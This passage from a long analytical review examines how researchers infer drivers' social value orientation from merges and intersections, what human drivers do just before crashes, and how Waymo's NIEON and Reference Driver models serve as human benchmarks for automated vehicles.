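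An observer who sees her yield can therefore conclude that her angle is above 31°, but not how far above. If she later goes first in a merge where the threshold is 50°, her angle must be between 31° and 50°. Both conclusions assume that the observer has the right payoffs and that the driver's angle stayed the same. Researchers studying recorded driving have to supply the payoffs themselves, whereas a psychologist's test states them.

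### Ninety-two highway merges

Drivers in a real merge continuously adjust to each other, so Schwarting and colleagues model the merge as a game. Each driver picks the steering and acceleration that maximise their utility over the next few seconds, and the best choice depends on what the other driver does. A computer searches for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own plan.

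The outcomes in the formula combine considerations such as delay, comfort, progress and the distance between cars. Schwarting and colleagues learned how much each one matters from recordings of US Highway 101 in a public dataset called NGSIM. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for rewards that would make the recorded driving a sensible choice. (Other researchers learn rewards by asking people to compare drives.) They then estimated each driver's angle as follows:

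1. Take a range of candidate angles for the driver.
2. Solve the game for each candidate to predict the path that such a driver would take.
3. Compare the predictions with the path the driver actually took, and give more weight to the candidates that came closer.
4. Repeat as the car moves, so that the estimate can change during the merge.

If the driver brakes, for example, a prosocial candidate that predicted braking gains weight and an egoistic one that predicted constant speed loses it.

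The researchers tested the method on 92 merges by comparing predicted and actual positions. The table gives the squared error relative to a baseline.

| How the model treats other drivers | Squared error |
|---|---|
| As obstacles that keep to their lane | 1.000 |
| As egoistic players in the game | 0.947 |
| As players with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| As players whose angle can change during the merge | 0.753 |

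The full method reduced the squared error by 25%, and most of this came from the angle rather than from the game. The typical distance between the predicted and actual positions fell by about 13%, which is still useful for an AV that has to predict whether a gap will stay open. But the improvement doesn't establish that drivers differ in their concern for others, because any adjustable number that made a simulated driver more or less likely to brake might have improved the predictions.

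Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than drivers already on the highway, a difference that chance would produce less than 0.2% of the time. A likely explanation is that merging drivers run out of ramp, which makes yielding worse for them than for drivers with a clear lane ahead. If the learned rewards understate that disadvantage, the method will attribute the difference to the drivers' motives. The two groups are unlikely to be different kinds of people, since everyone on a highway had to merge onto it and soon has others merging in front of them.

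The estimates also changed within a single merge. In one example, both drivers looked egoistic after two seconds, and the highway driver left too small a gap for the other car to merge. By five seconds, she had dropped back and her estimated angle had risen. Once the other car had merged, she closed the gap and looked egoistic again.

That last change may not reflect anything about her. In a simulation where the researchers set the other driver's true angle to 80°, the estimate was vague until the two cars started to compete for space. It then settled close to the true value and drifted away again after the merge. Once a driver is no longer interacting with anyone, her driving provides no evidence of her motives, even though the computer still produces an estimate.

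### Competitive moves that help both drivers

SVO requires researchers to label every outcome as either the driver's own or somebody else's. Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023), in *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, point out that this doesn't work well for avoiding a collision, which benefits both drivers. They propose an interaction preference value, an angle θ that weighs individual rewards against a group reward:

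utility = cos(θ) × individual reward + sin(θ) × group reward

The individual reward is higher when the driver makes progress and keeps to a normal path through the intersection. The group reward is higher when the two cars are further apart at their closest point and reach that point later. Zhao and colleagues estimate θ much as Schwarting and colleagues estimate φ, by simulating drivers with many different values and finding those whose paths best match the real driver's.

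Researchers filmed a Shanghai intersection for 100 minutes at rush hour and extracted 613 encounters between a left-turning car and an oncoming car going straight, which had priority. In the table, the lead is how far ahead of the oncoming car the turning car would have cleared the crossing point if both had kept their initial speeds.

| What the turning driver did | Turning driver's angle | Oncoming driver's angle | Initial lead |
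|---|---|---|---|
| Yielded | 11° | 1° | −5.6 seconds |
| Went first, cooperatively | 15° | 3° | 2.8 seconds |
| Went first, competitively | −19° | −2° | 3.5 seconds |

The competitive turns were not clearly more dangerous than the cooperative ones, as the time gap between the two cars at the crossing point did not differ significantly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that drivers turn competitively mainly when they have time to spare. The larger initial lead in competitive turns is consistent with this, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

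Zhao and colleagues then simulated both styles. With a lead of 2.5 seconds, only the competitive turn caused a collision. With 3.5 seconds, both were safe, but the competitive driver got across barely sooner and left a smaller gap. A driver who cared only about time and safety would have no reason to turn this way, yet real drivers did it repeatedly. The researchers think the turning driver accelerates to signal that she won't stop.

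Another pattern is even harder to describe as selfish. An oncoming driver with priority slows down to let another driver turn, and the turning driver accelerates to accept the offer. The method scores her as competitive at that moment, though hesitating would have left both cars waiting. She is polite throughout, but her score becomes cooperative only once she has a safe gap and slows down.

A negative angle therefore doesn't show ill will, and an engineer who removed every competitive move from the training data would also remove the accepted offers. But this doesn't justify copying all of them. The simulated turn with 3.5 seconds to spare was somewhat less safe because it was used to send a signal, and the simulation couldn't show whether the oncoming driver would have been confused without it.

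### Planners with an SVO

The same formula can control a car. Schwarting and colleagues use it in a planner that estimates the angles of nearby drivers, adopts its own angle and plans accordingly. They suggest that the AV's angle could depend on the situation, becoming more competitive in a merge, or that the user could set it.

Early planners gave simulated cars a fixed social value orientation, an angle that represents how much weight a driver gives to others' interests relative to their own. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) trained groups of AVs to help a vehicle merge onto a highway. They report that traffic flowed best and most safely when the AVs were neither wholly selfish nor wholly selfless. In one illustration, two AVs line up to slow down a human driver so that another human driver can reach an exit. This is altruistic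 towards the exiting driver, but it delays the driver behind the AVs without that driver's consent.

In *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022) trained cars with social value orientation angles from 0° to 90° to deal with one simulated pedestrian on a straight road. The cars' driving styles ranged from aggressive to prosocial, and some cars learned to stop short of the pedestrian to make crossing easier.

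Zhao and colleagues let their car switch angles. It is mildly competitive (−22.5°) when the other driver seems clearly cooperative or when it has a lead of more than three seconds, and cooperative (45°) otherwise. In simulated traffic, it accepted more offers from cooperative drivers than other planners did. But when they added a similar switching rule to a simpler planner, which predicted the other car's path without accounting for how that car would react, some runs ended in a crash, which suggests that competitive driving is safe only if the car can anticipate others' responses.

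More recent work often redefines "the other" as a group of vehicles. *Learn2Drive* (2025) describes a controller that weighs an AV's own performance against that of the surrounding human-driven vehicles. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) deals with congestion at bottlenecks, and weighs each car's own delay against the extra delay it causes everyone else on the road. Under that definition, a car could count as altruistic for refusing to let one driver merge if stopping would delay fifty others, though the driver waiting to merge would probably not see it that way.

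Other planners don't use an angle. *MPCFormer* (2025) learns from data how strongly nearby vehicles influence one another. In one simulated case, the car left the highway successfully in 96% of runs, compared with 72% and 39% for two rival planners. Success in simulation doesn't show that people would like the car. *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a test in which people preferred a planner that responded to others' intentions over one that didn't interact with them. They had no significant preference between the interaction-aware planner and a simpler rule-based one.

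Researchers also disagree about whether human drivers would exploit a courteous AV. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews field studies in which human drivers cut in abruptly in front of AVs, and recordings in which they followed AVs more closely than human-driven cars. Critics offer other explanations, such as how much drivers trust the technology. If people take advantage, an AV that always behaves as if φ were 90° would cause long delays for its passengers and the drivers behind it.

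### Norms from a crossing game

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used data from a game rather than from traffic. They had 96 people play 3,456 rounds in which one player controlled a car and the other a pedestrian. Each player started with 50 points and lost some whenever they changed speed. Whoever crossed first gained 50 points. If they collided, the driver lost 100 points and the pedestrian lost 150.

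In the best rounds, one player soon yielded and the other went ahead. Yang and colleagues calculated an SVO angle for each player and found that the sum of the two angles quickly reached about 90° in these rounds but stayed below 90° in rounds that ended in a collision. They conclude that people coordinate well when their values complement each other.

Their formula calculates each player's angle from the average speed of both players so far and the player's own current speed. When the two angles are combined, the average speeds cancel out. The total is then 90° whenever the two players' current speeds, adjusted to a common scale, are average overall. It is lower when the pair is moving faster and higher when the pair is moving more slowly. The finding about collisions therefore shows only that players collided when neither slowed down, which is true and useful to a planner but reveals little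 about what either of them valued.

Yang and colleagues instructed a language model to follow three norms: make the outcome predictable, complement the other player's priorities, and recognise who has the advantage. They then trained a small, fast program to copy the model's decisions and had it play against people. Pairs made up of the program and a person scored 43% more in total than pairs of people did.

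The researchers also trained programs to imitate the human players, and none did as well. The program trained only on the best human rounds did worse than those trained on a wider mixture, probably because it had no examples of players recovering from a bad start. The British draft principle would compare AVs with drivers who follow the rules and pay attention. Such careful selection may be right for setting a standard, but a car trained only on trips that went well may not respond properly when something goes wrong.

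The norm about advantage is morally awkward. When neither player had a head start, the car still tended to go first, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the pedestrian's larger penalty for a collision. On a real road, this would mean pedestrians give way because cars can kill them. A planner that adopted the norm would coordinate smoothly with people while taking advantage of their vulnerability. The British draft, by contrast, asks AVs to be considerate to those most at risk.

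### Haste, poor sight and selfishness

A researcher who assumes the wrong payoffs can mistake a considerate driver for a selfish one. In the invented merge, going first was worth 4 to the driver on the main road and −3 to the other driver. Suppose three drivers on the main road each go first. One is selfish. Another is considerate but late for a hospital appointment, so going first is worth 8 to him. The third is also considerate but has misjudged the other car's speed and believes going first is worth 0 to its driver. Yielding has the same value as before in all three cases.

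| Driver | Value of going first (self, other) as the driver sees it | Yields only above | Actual angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 4, −3 | 31° | 20° |
| Late | 8, −3 | 54° | 45° |
| Misjudges the speed | 4, 0 | 56° | 45° |

All three take the same path. A researcher who assumes the original payoffs will conclude that they all have angles below 31°, which is wrong for two of them.

This hardly matters for predicting the next second of driving, since all three cars will be in the gap, but it matters a great deal for learning what good drivers care about. The driver who misjudged the speed would presumably want a car that judged it better, and an AV that copied his path would repeat his mistake as though it were his preference.

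Some formulas make the problem worse by leaving out the driver's options altogether. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, calculate φ from how far two cars have just moved:

φ = arctan (distance the other car moved / distance the driver's own car moved)

If both cars cover 20 metres, the driver scores 45° and looks prosocial. If she covers only 5 metres because she is stuck behind a lorry while the other car covers 20, she scores 76° and looks close to altruistic, though she may feel no goodwill towards the other driver. The researchers use the angle together with the cars' relative distance, speed and acceleration to estimate whether a driver is about to yield. This use is reasonable, but the angle is not a reliable measure of her character.

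Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object in *SocialDriveGen* that a single angle also doesn't distinguish selfish drivers from reckless ones. A selfish driver looks after his own safety and neglects other people's, while a reckless driver neglects both. The interaction preference value has a similar weakness. Because it counts collision avoidance entirely as a group reward, a driver at 0° doesn't try to avoid a crash, even one that would kill him.

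Tian and colleagues add a second number, which sets how much a driver cares about safety and comfort compared with completing a manoeuvre. They also argue that drivers can consider other people's interests only if they can infer them. For example, a driver can see that another car is running out of ramp, but not that its driver is late for a hospital appointment. These distinctions are sensible, but the researchers use them to generate varied traffic for testing AVs, not to interpret real drivers. Inferring both numbers from a single merge would be harder than inferring one, because the same evidence would have to determine two unknowns.

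Local habits are another source of error. *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) finds that drivers in New York City tended to speed up as they approached an intersection, while drivers at a second location may have hesitated. If everyone in a city speeds up at intersections, a driver who does so may be no more selfish than one who hesitates elsewhere.

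Changes in φ over time raise the question of whether it measures a lasting trait. Psychologists generally treat SVO as fairly stable, and *SocialTraj* (2025), which uses it to predict drivers' paths, assumes that it stays consistent for at least a short time. Yet the highway driver in Schwarting and colleagues' example seemed to become more prosocial and then egoistic again within one merge. It is more likely that she noticed the other car, or that slowing down became less inconvenient, than that her character changed twice. A "dynamic" SVO is better understood as describing how cooperatively someone is driving at that moment.

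Researchers could separate some of these explanations by following the same drivers for months. A selfish driver would push in on a quiet Sunday as well as on the way to work, while a driver who was merely late for work would push in only on the commute. Eye tracking and replays, on the road or in a simulator, could show whether the driver had noticed the other vehicle. The drivers could also take a slider test. If the angles from the test agreed with those estimated from their driving, researchers would have better reason to call both social value orientation.

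### From courtesy to crashes

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists fairness, courtesy and harm minimisation as principles that researchers have tried to build into planners. Merges, unlike crash dilemmas, are common and easy to record, so measuring courtesy in merges would be useful if it also revealed something about how drivers weigh harm.

The SVO formula applies the same weights whatever is at stake, which implies that a driver's angle in ordinary merges also predicts her choices when lives are at risk. A driver with an angle of 31° gives another person's outcome 60% of the weight she gives her own. In de Melo and colleagues' tunnel experiment, if turning into the wall carries a 50% risk to herself, she should turn once the risk to each of the five pedestrians exceeds about 17%, since 5 × 0.6 × 17% is roughly 50%. Researchers could test this by estimating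 drivers' angles from merges in a simulator and then giving them the tunnel task.

There are good reasons to expect the prediction to fail. A driver who gives up a few seconds to let someone merge may not be willing to give up her life for someone else. Conversely, a driver who never lets anyone in may see merging as a harmless contest, yet still steer into a wall to avoid a child. In a real emergency, a driver may not have time to act on any priority.

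Even a successful prediction would cover only part of the problem, because SVO measures how drivers weigh themselves against other people but not how they rank those people. Whether a car should hit an adult or a child, or a motorcyclist with or without a helmet, is a choice between two other people, and no SVO angle from 0° (egoist) to 90° (altruist) helps to make it. SVO therefore can't address most of the attributes in the Moral Machine.

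The formula also requires a "self", which an AV lacks. A human driver who yields gives up her own time, while a driverless taxi gives up its passenger's time, or the company's if it is empty. Letting passengers set the angle, as Schwarting and colleagues suggest, would be fairly harmless if it affected only how readily the car lets others merge. If the same setting also determined how much weight the car gave to a cyclist's danger, passengers could get a quicker ride by putting other people at risk. Designers could prevent this by applying the angle only to delay and comfort and setting separate limits on risk. Schwarting and colleagues' planner already treats some safety requirements as constraints that no angle can override.

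Recorded driving may be more useful for studying the ordinary choices that the crash surveys left out. To estimate how much delay drivers think a given reduction in a cyclist's risk is worth, recordings of drivers overtaking cyclists would be a better source than recordings of merges. Drivers overtaking a cyclist trade their own time against the cyclist's danger, while merging drivers mostly trade their own time against someone else's time. Researchers would still have to separate selfishness from haste and misjudgement before an engineer used the result as a weight.

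## What human drivers do just before a crash

Drivers about to crash have far less time to decide than drivers letting another car merge, who usually have several seconds. What drivers do just before a crash shows their priorities only if they had at least two options, noticed both and could still act on one. The situation is a crash dilemma only if, in addition, every option would hurt somebody.

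*Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018), a World Economic Forum opinion piece, calls it "vanishingly unlikely" that a driver headed for a fatal collision would have only one other path, that this path would also lead to a fatal collision, and that there would still be time to steer into it. It adds that such crashes never appear in the news or in court decisions.

The first argument is reasonable, but the second is weaker. If a driver swerves around a lorry and hits a cyclist, a reporter will probably call it an accident, and the driver may too. Pradhan and colleagues surprised drivers in a simulator, and none of them described their crash as an ethical choice.

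No published study appears to have counted how often drivers in recorded crashes had a choice between victims. To count a crash, researchers would have to establish that the driver could not avoid a collision, that a second path was open, that somebody was on it, and that the driver saw all this in time to choose. Existing data cover only parts of the question.

### Braking, steering and doing nothing

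The best evidence on what drivers do comes from cameras and sensors in their cars. *Steering or braking avoidance response in SHRP2 rear-end crashes and near-crashes* (Sarkar, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) uses data from a US project that recorded more than 3,000 people over nearly 40 million miles of driving in the early 2010s. It analyses 286 events in which a driver came dangerously close to the car ahead, eight of which were crashes and the rest near-crashes.

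In 255 events (89%) the driver only braked, and in 31 (11%) the driver braked and steered into another lane. The researchers judged that 180 of the drivers had a feasible escape path. At least 149 of these (180 minus the 31 who steered) braked but stayed in their lane. Braking was usually enough, since few of them crashed.

At most eight events in the sample could have forced the driver to choose a victim, because the other 278 were near-crashes, in which the driver avoided a collision. In four of the eight, the driver was looking away when the danger developed. But Sarkar and colleagues left out events with pedestrians, cyclists or heavy trucks, so the sample provides no evidence about the conflicts that worry people most.

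A sample made up almost entirely of near-crashes can't show how often drivers do nothing, because drivers who do nothing are more likely to crash. Kaplan and Prato (2012) found no avoidance manoeuvre in 68% of crashes in a national US database for 2009. Sarkar and colleagues cite this figure but doubt it. Such databases depend on witnesses and physical traces such as skid marks, and more than 60% of drivers' responses in this kind of data were coded "unknown". In-car recordings show that drivers braked or steered in most crashes, so the true share who do nothing is probably well below 68%.

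The usual manoeuvre also depends on the type of crash. *A Preliminary Characterisation of Driver Manoeuvres in Road Departure Crashes* used event data recorders, which store data from the last few seconds before impact, to study US crashes in which a car left the road. Steering was the most common response, followed by braking. This makes sense, because a driver drifting off the road needs to steer back, while one closing in on another car needs to slow down.

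Event data recorders show little about why a driver acted. When NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, studied them for Congress, the rules required only five seconds of data before a crash, with two readings per second. Those readings of the car's speed and controls can show that a driver swerved, but not whether she had seen the pedestrian she hit.

### Attention and response times

Many drivers in the American recordings had little chance to weigh their options. In 126 of the 286 events, the driver was looking away when the car came within ten seconds of a collision at its current closing speed. In 190 events, the driver was doing something besides driving. This doesn't show that distraction caused the events, because Sarkar and colleagues don't report how often drivers are distracted during ordinary driving.

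They also trained a computer model to predict whether each driver would only brake or also steer. The most useful inputs were how close the collision was when the driver reacted and when the driver first saw the threat, followed by whether there was an escape path. The length and direction of the driver's last glance away also helped. None of the inputs described what drivers cared about, so the study couldn't compare the influence of attention with that of values.

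The model's reported accuracy of 96% is probably too high. The published percentages match a test set of 145 events, about half of them involving steering, but the study had only 29 usable steering events. The researchers had copied these events to balance the data, and the test set apparently included copies of events used to train the model. Always guessing "brake" would have been right 89% of the time in the original sample.

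Human reaction time varies with the situation. Drivers respond faster when the car ahead is close or brakes hard, and more slowly when the danger develops gradually. The measured time also depends on when researchers start timing. In a British simulator experiment, drivers took around 3.5 to 4.5 seconds to brake or steer after an oncoming car began to turn towards their lane. For part of that time they couldn't tell where the other car was going, so they weren't necessarily slow to react.

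### How surprise leads to a manoeuvre

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain both when drivers respond and what they do. Its model, which Waymo partly funded and uses to assess its own cars, applies active inference, a theory from neuroscience that living things act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. A driver, for example, expects to keep moving along her lane without hitting anything.

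The simulated driver repeats these steps every 0.2 seconds:

1. **It perceives the other car.** It can't observe the other car's speed directly, so it estimates speed and distance from how large the car looks and how quickly that size grows. It doesn't notice growth below a certain threshold.
2. **It predicts what the other car will do.** It generates 75 possible futures covering the next six seconds, and favours those in which the other car obeys the rules, for example by staying in its lane. If the car breaks a rule, the simulated driver revises this belief and considers anything the car could physically do.
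3. **It accumulates surprise.** It compares what it expects from its current plan with the best outcome it could hope for. The shortfall is the surprise, which it adds to a running total.
4. **It makes a new plan if the total reaches 1.** It tries 100 combinations of braking, accelerating and steering, generates new ones similar to the best ten, and repeats this for ten rounds. It then follows the best plan it has found. If the total is still below 1, it keeps its old plan and extends it by one step.

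The first step explains why drivers may notice a slowing car late. The apparent size of a car straight ahead grows at a rate roughly equal to its width multiplied by the closing speed and divided by the square of the distance. With the model's threshold and a car 1.72 metres wide, the simulated driver notices the approach only if the closing speed exceeds about 3 metres per second at a distance of 50 metres, or 12.5 metres per second at 100 metres.

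The third step explains why urgent threats get faster responses. The rule is

new total = old total + rate × surprise

If a mild threat adds 0.1 at each step, the simulated driver needs ten steps, or two seconds, to reach 1. A severe threat that adds 0.5 needs only two steps, or 0.4 seconds.

In one simulation, two cars travel at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), 1.5 seconds apart, and the one in front brakes hard. The simulated driver behind takes 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to react, and 0.2 seconds to move its foot to the brake, so its car starts to slow down after 1.4 seconds.

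At lower speeds, the simulated driver brakes rather than swerves because slowing down carries a smaller penalty in the model than leaving the lane. At higher speeds, stopping means losing more speed, so the driver more often swerves or brakes and swerves together.

### The preferences built into the model

Schumann and colleagues wrote five preferences into the model. The simulated driver tries to keep its desired speed, stay in its lane and on the road, and avoid harsh braking or steering. It also tries to avoid collisions, or at least reduce the speed of impact, and to keep enough distance to stop if the car ahead brakes suddenly. Another term rewards gathering useful information, but it made little difference in these emergencies.

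The preprint, which Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, lists some of the values:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Leaving the road | −15,000 |
| Collision at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) | −10,000 |
| Driving on a lane boundary or in an oncoming lane | −1,000 |

The human data don't show that drivers would rather crash than leave the road, even though the table, read as a moral ranking, makes leaving the road worse than hitting another car at 36 km/h. The researchers set the table's values by hand to make the model behave like people. When they varied the values one at a time, changing the value of a collision made the fit much worse, while changing the values for leaving the road or the lane made no statistically significant difference.

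The collision value depends on the speed of impact, not on who gets hurt. It doesn't separate the driver's injuries from anyone else's, so the model has no social value orientation. It also doesn't rank children above adults or five people above one.

Every test involved only one other vehicle, so neither the people nor the simulated driver ever had to choose between victims. The results are therefore not evidence that human drivers lack moral priorities. To study how drivers choose between victims, researchers would have to put somebody in the escape path and give the model a separate value for hitting that person.

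### How well the model matches people

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human drivers in three kinds of conflict.

| Conflict | Human data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes | Published brake response times, and in-car recordings from the US and Africa | The model braked sooner and harder in more urgent cases, as people do |
| An oncoming car enters the driver's lane | 21 or 22 drivers per version in a British simulator | Similar escapes and collisions, but the model missed differences in steering times |
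| A car turns into the driver's path at an intersection | 26 drivers per version in a Canadian simulator | Similar pattern of collisions, with typical response times mostly within 0.2 seconds |

The intersection, the third conflict, is the most convincing test of the model because the researchers adjusted 13 of its parameters by hand to match the first two conflicts, then kept the same values for this one.

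The oncoming-car scenario shows how a driver can crash without choosing to. In one version, the car cut steeply across the road, and most participants steered behind it, towards the opposite lane. In another, it only partly entered their lane, and they usually passed it on the shoulder side. But when it came at an angle between these two, heading straight for them, most hit it.

The model collided in 82% of its runs of that version. It couldn't reliably predict whether the other car would keep crossing or turn back, and its assumption that drivers follow the rules favored the prediction that the car would turn back. It therefore braked and waited until no good escape remained. When the researchers had it evaluate ten times as many plans, the collision rate fell to 52%. Limited planning explains some of the crashes, while uncertainty and the mistaken assumption about the other driver probably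 explain much of the rest.

People's response times varied more than the model's. In the harder version of the intersection test, where the other car didn't stop before turning, about one in ten participants crashed without any visible reaction. Schumann and colleagues suggest that these people may have been distracted, which the model never is.

The choice between braking and swerving behind another car is less well tested. At least 149 of the 180 American drivers with an escape path only braked, in a sample that excluded cars that never reached 54 km/h. Schumann and colleagues, however, cite Sarkar and colleagues, among others, for the claim that drivers tend to swerve when they have an escape path. The real events may have been less urgent than the simulated ones, in which the car ahead brakes hard until it stops. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that existing studies lack the detail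 needed to test the model's choices rigorously.

Some changes that made the model less human also made it safer. When Schumann and colleagues removed its assumption that others will follow the rules, it avoided nearly every crash at the intersection. But it was then far too cautious in ordinary traffic, because it had to plan for everything another car could do. When the model reacted immediately, without accumulating surprise, it avoided every crash in the harder intersection test but caused crashes in one version of the oncoming-car test by stopping in the other car's way.

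An AV that copied these drivers exactly would also repeat their crashes, which they presumably wanted to avoid.

### Habit, skill and attention

Drivers' reactions in an emergency can reveal their habits, such as braking without using an open lane, and how well they control a car. On a US test track, NHTSA found that drivers tended to brake and steer in realistic emergencies and sometimes steered too much. FMCSA's *CMV Driving Tips*, a guide from the US regulator of trucks and buses, cites a 2005 study of commercial drivers that linked 14% of safety-critical events to inadequate evasive action, which includes steering or braking too little and failing to slow down early for stopped traffic.

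Emergency behaviour is much poorer evidence of drivers' considered priorities. As in the simulator, a driver who swerves away from a lorry and hits a cyclist may have put her own life first, or she may not have seen him.

Braking in a straight line is just as hard to interpret. A driver who brakes and hits a child ahead of her, instead of swerving into an adult, hasn't shown that she values the adult more. Most drivers in the American recordings also braked without swerving when nobody's life depended on the choice of lane.

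### Choices made before the emergency

Drivers have more time to choose their speed and their distance from others, and these choices often determine whether an emergency becomes a crash. Suppose two drivers pass a row of parked cars, one at 40 km/h and the other at 50 km/h. Both take 1.4 seconds to start braking, as in the simulation above, and then slow down by 7 metres per second every second.

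| | 40 km/h | 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before braking starts | 15.6 m | 19.4 m |
| Distance while braking | 8.8 m | 13.8 m |
| Total | 24.4 m | 33.2 m |

If a child steps out 25 metres ahead, a driver travelling at 40 km/h stops just in time, while one travelling at 50 km/h hits the child at about 39 km/h. Both react equally quickly and brake equally hard, so a recording of their emergency behaviour alone would show no difference in how much they care about the child. The difference is in the speed they chose beforehand. The faster driver gained nine seconds over half a kilometre by putting pedestrians at greater risk.

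Following distance involves a similar trade-off. The model's safety margin assumes that a driver needs one second to respond if the car ahead brakes suddenly. If both cars can brake equally hard, a driver at 90 km/h needs a gap of at least 25 metres. A driver who follows more closely accepts a risk to herself and the people in front, perhaps to discourage others from cutting in. A driver who looks at her phone has also made a choice earlier, even if she has none left by the time she looks up.

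Waymo says the model can also represent how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. Schumann and colleagues' three tests against human drivers didn't examine this, since each began with another vehicle creating a sudden danger. A test of anticipation would reveal more about drivers' priorities, because a driver who slows down before a blind corner gives up time to protect someone she may never see.

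Like merges, speed and distance can still mislead researchers about a driver's moral priorities if the driver is late or hasn't noticed the speed limit. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing the same driver on the same street at the same time of day, with and without children on the pavement. If the driver regularly slowed down only when children were there, neither lateness nor a missed speed limit would easily explain the difference.

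## Automated vehicles compared with human drivers in crashes

A driver can protect other people by reacting well in an emergency or by driving in a way that prevents one. Researchers compare AVs with human drivers on these skills mainly through counterfactual simulations and crash rates per mile. A counterfactual simulation replays a recorded conflict with a different driver in one of the vehicles. The replay usually starts when the danger begins, so it tests reactions. Crash rates reflect both reactions and earlier caution, but they also depend on which roads a car uses and who reports crashes.

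### Replaying fatal crashes with an attentive driver

Waymo's NIEON model simulates a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict, which is what the letters stand for. As *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains, researchers fitted it to the response times of human drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. The response time follows a straight line:

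response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is roughly how long the danger takes to become obvious. It is short when a car cuts in sharply and longer when a car drifts slowly across the lane marking.

Waymo can make the test harder or easier by changing the intercept. If the intercept rose by 0.3 seconds, a simulated driver at 40 km/h would travel another 3.3 metres before braking and would be easier for an AV to outperform. For conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, Waymo uses a smaller intercept than for conflicts with other vehicles, so its car has to match a simulated driver who reacts faster. The company chooses the intercept according to how much risk it considers acceptable, so NIEON reflects Waymo's safety standard as well as how people drive.

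Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested Waymo's software and NIEON in reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers and other road users. The crashes happened over ten years in the area of Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operates. In each reconstruction, someone else created the danger and the simulated driver had to respond.

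| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts replayed | 16 | 16 |
| Collisions prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

Waymo's software left 7% of the original injury risk and NIEON left 16%, so the risk with the software was less than half the risk with an attentive human. However, the software prevented only two more collisions than NIEON, and 16 conflicts is a small sample. The paper also reports that the software had a lower injury risk than NIEON in every event. This is hard to understand for the ten conflicts in which NIEON avoided the collision, unless the simulation still assigned NIEON some risk in them.

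NIEON is a higher standard than drivers on real roads because, as Scanlon and colleagues point out, no human is always attentive and performs so consistently. Even a driver who sometimes reacts as quickly as NIEON may at other times be looking at a phone.

The choice of crashes is a more serious limit. A collection of fatal crashes contains only conflicts that ended badly with human drivers. It would probably not include situations that people find easy but Waymo's software might mishandle. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that one of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 concerned manual traffic control. Most drivers understand a police officer who waves them through a junction, so few fatal crashes would test whether an AV understands the same signal.

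Scanlon and colleagues also distinguish between staying out of a conflict and avoiding a collision once in one. Their replays measure only the second, so two cars that reacted equally well would get the same result even if one entered twice as many conflicts.

### What the newer Reference Driver adds

Waymo's newer benchmark, the Reference Driver (ReD), uses the active inference model that Schumann and colleagues built. NIEON mainly models when a driver reacts, but according to Waymo, ReD also simulates how the driver revises beliefs about the other vehicle and chooses between braking, swerving or both. This makes the comparison fairer in conflicts where the choice of manoeuvre matters more than a few tenths of a second in reaction time. Waymo also says ReD needs no human annotation, so engineers could run it on thousands of scenarios.

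The published model is less general than this suggests. Schumann and colleagues gave it only the traffic norms that each scenario needed, such as staying in lane or yielding at an intersection. They think a version with general norms is feasible, but they did not build one, to save computation. Their tests also included no pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo may have a more complete version, but the paper gives no evidence of how well it would work.

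It is also unclear why ReD should represent a "careful and competent" driver, as Waymo says it does, since the model reproduces people's crashes too. It crashed in 82% of runs of the hardest oncoming-car test, so an AV that crashed in 80% would pass if it only had to match ReD. Comparing ReD with the human data measures how closely it resembles the participants, but doesn't establish whether the law should accept a driver like that.

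### Who builds the yardstick

The ReD paper has seven authors, four of whom work at Waymo, including the corresponding author, Johan Engström. Waymo also partly funded the research. Engström co-wrote the SAE paper that tested Waymo's software against NIEON. Waymo therefore helps to design the model of a human driver that its software is tested against, and decides how quickly that modeled driver reacts.

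This doesn't show that the results are wrong. ReD came out of a partnership with Delft University of Technology and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Waymo has also released the research code under a licence that allows non-commercial use, including benchmarking for academic publications. A university could use the code to check how ReD behaves, but it would also need Waymo's driving software to repeat the whole comparison.

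A more likely problem is that researchers make a series of reasonable choices that all happen to help the company. They have to decide which crashes to replay, how quickly the human driver responds and how hard the driver brakes. An outside body could reduce this problem by choosing the crashes and setting the response times before anyone ran the AV's software. Waymo says it is working with regulators and standards organisations such as SAE to agree on how to use reference models. An agreement would help most if it took these decisions away from the company being tested.

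### Crashes per mile

Comparisons of crash rates depend much less on a model of human behaviour. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues examined 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of January 2025. They compared the cars' crash rates with human crash rates for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places.

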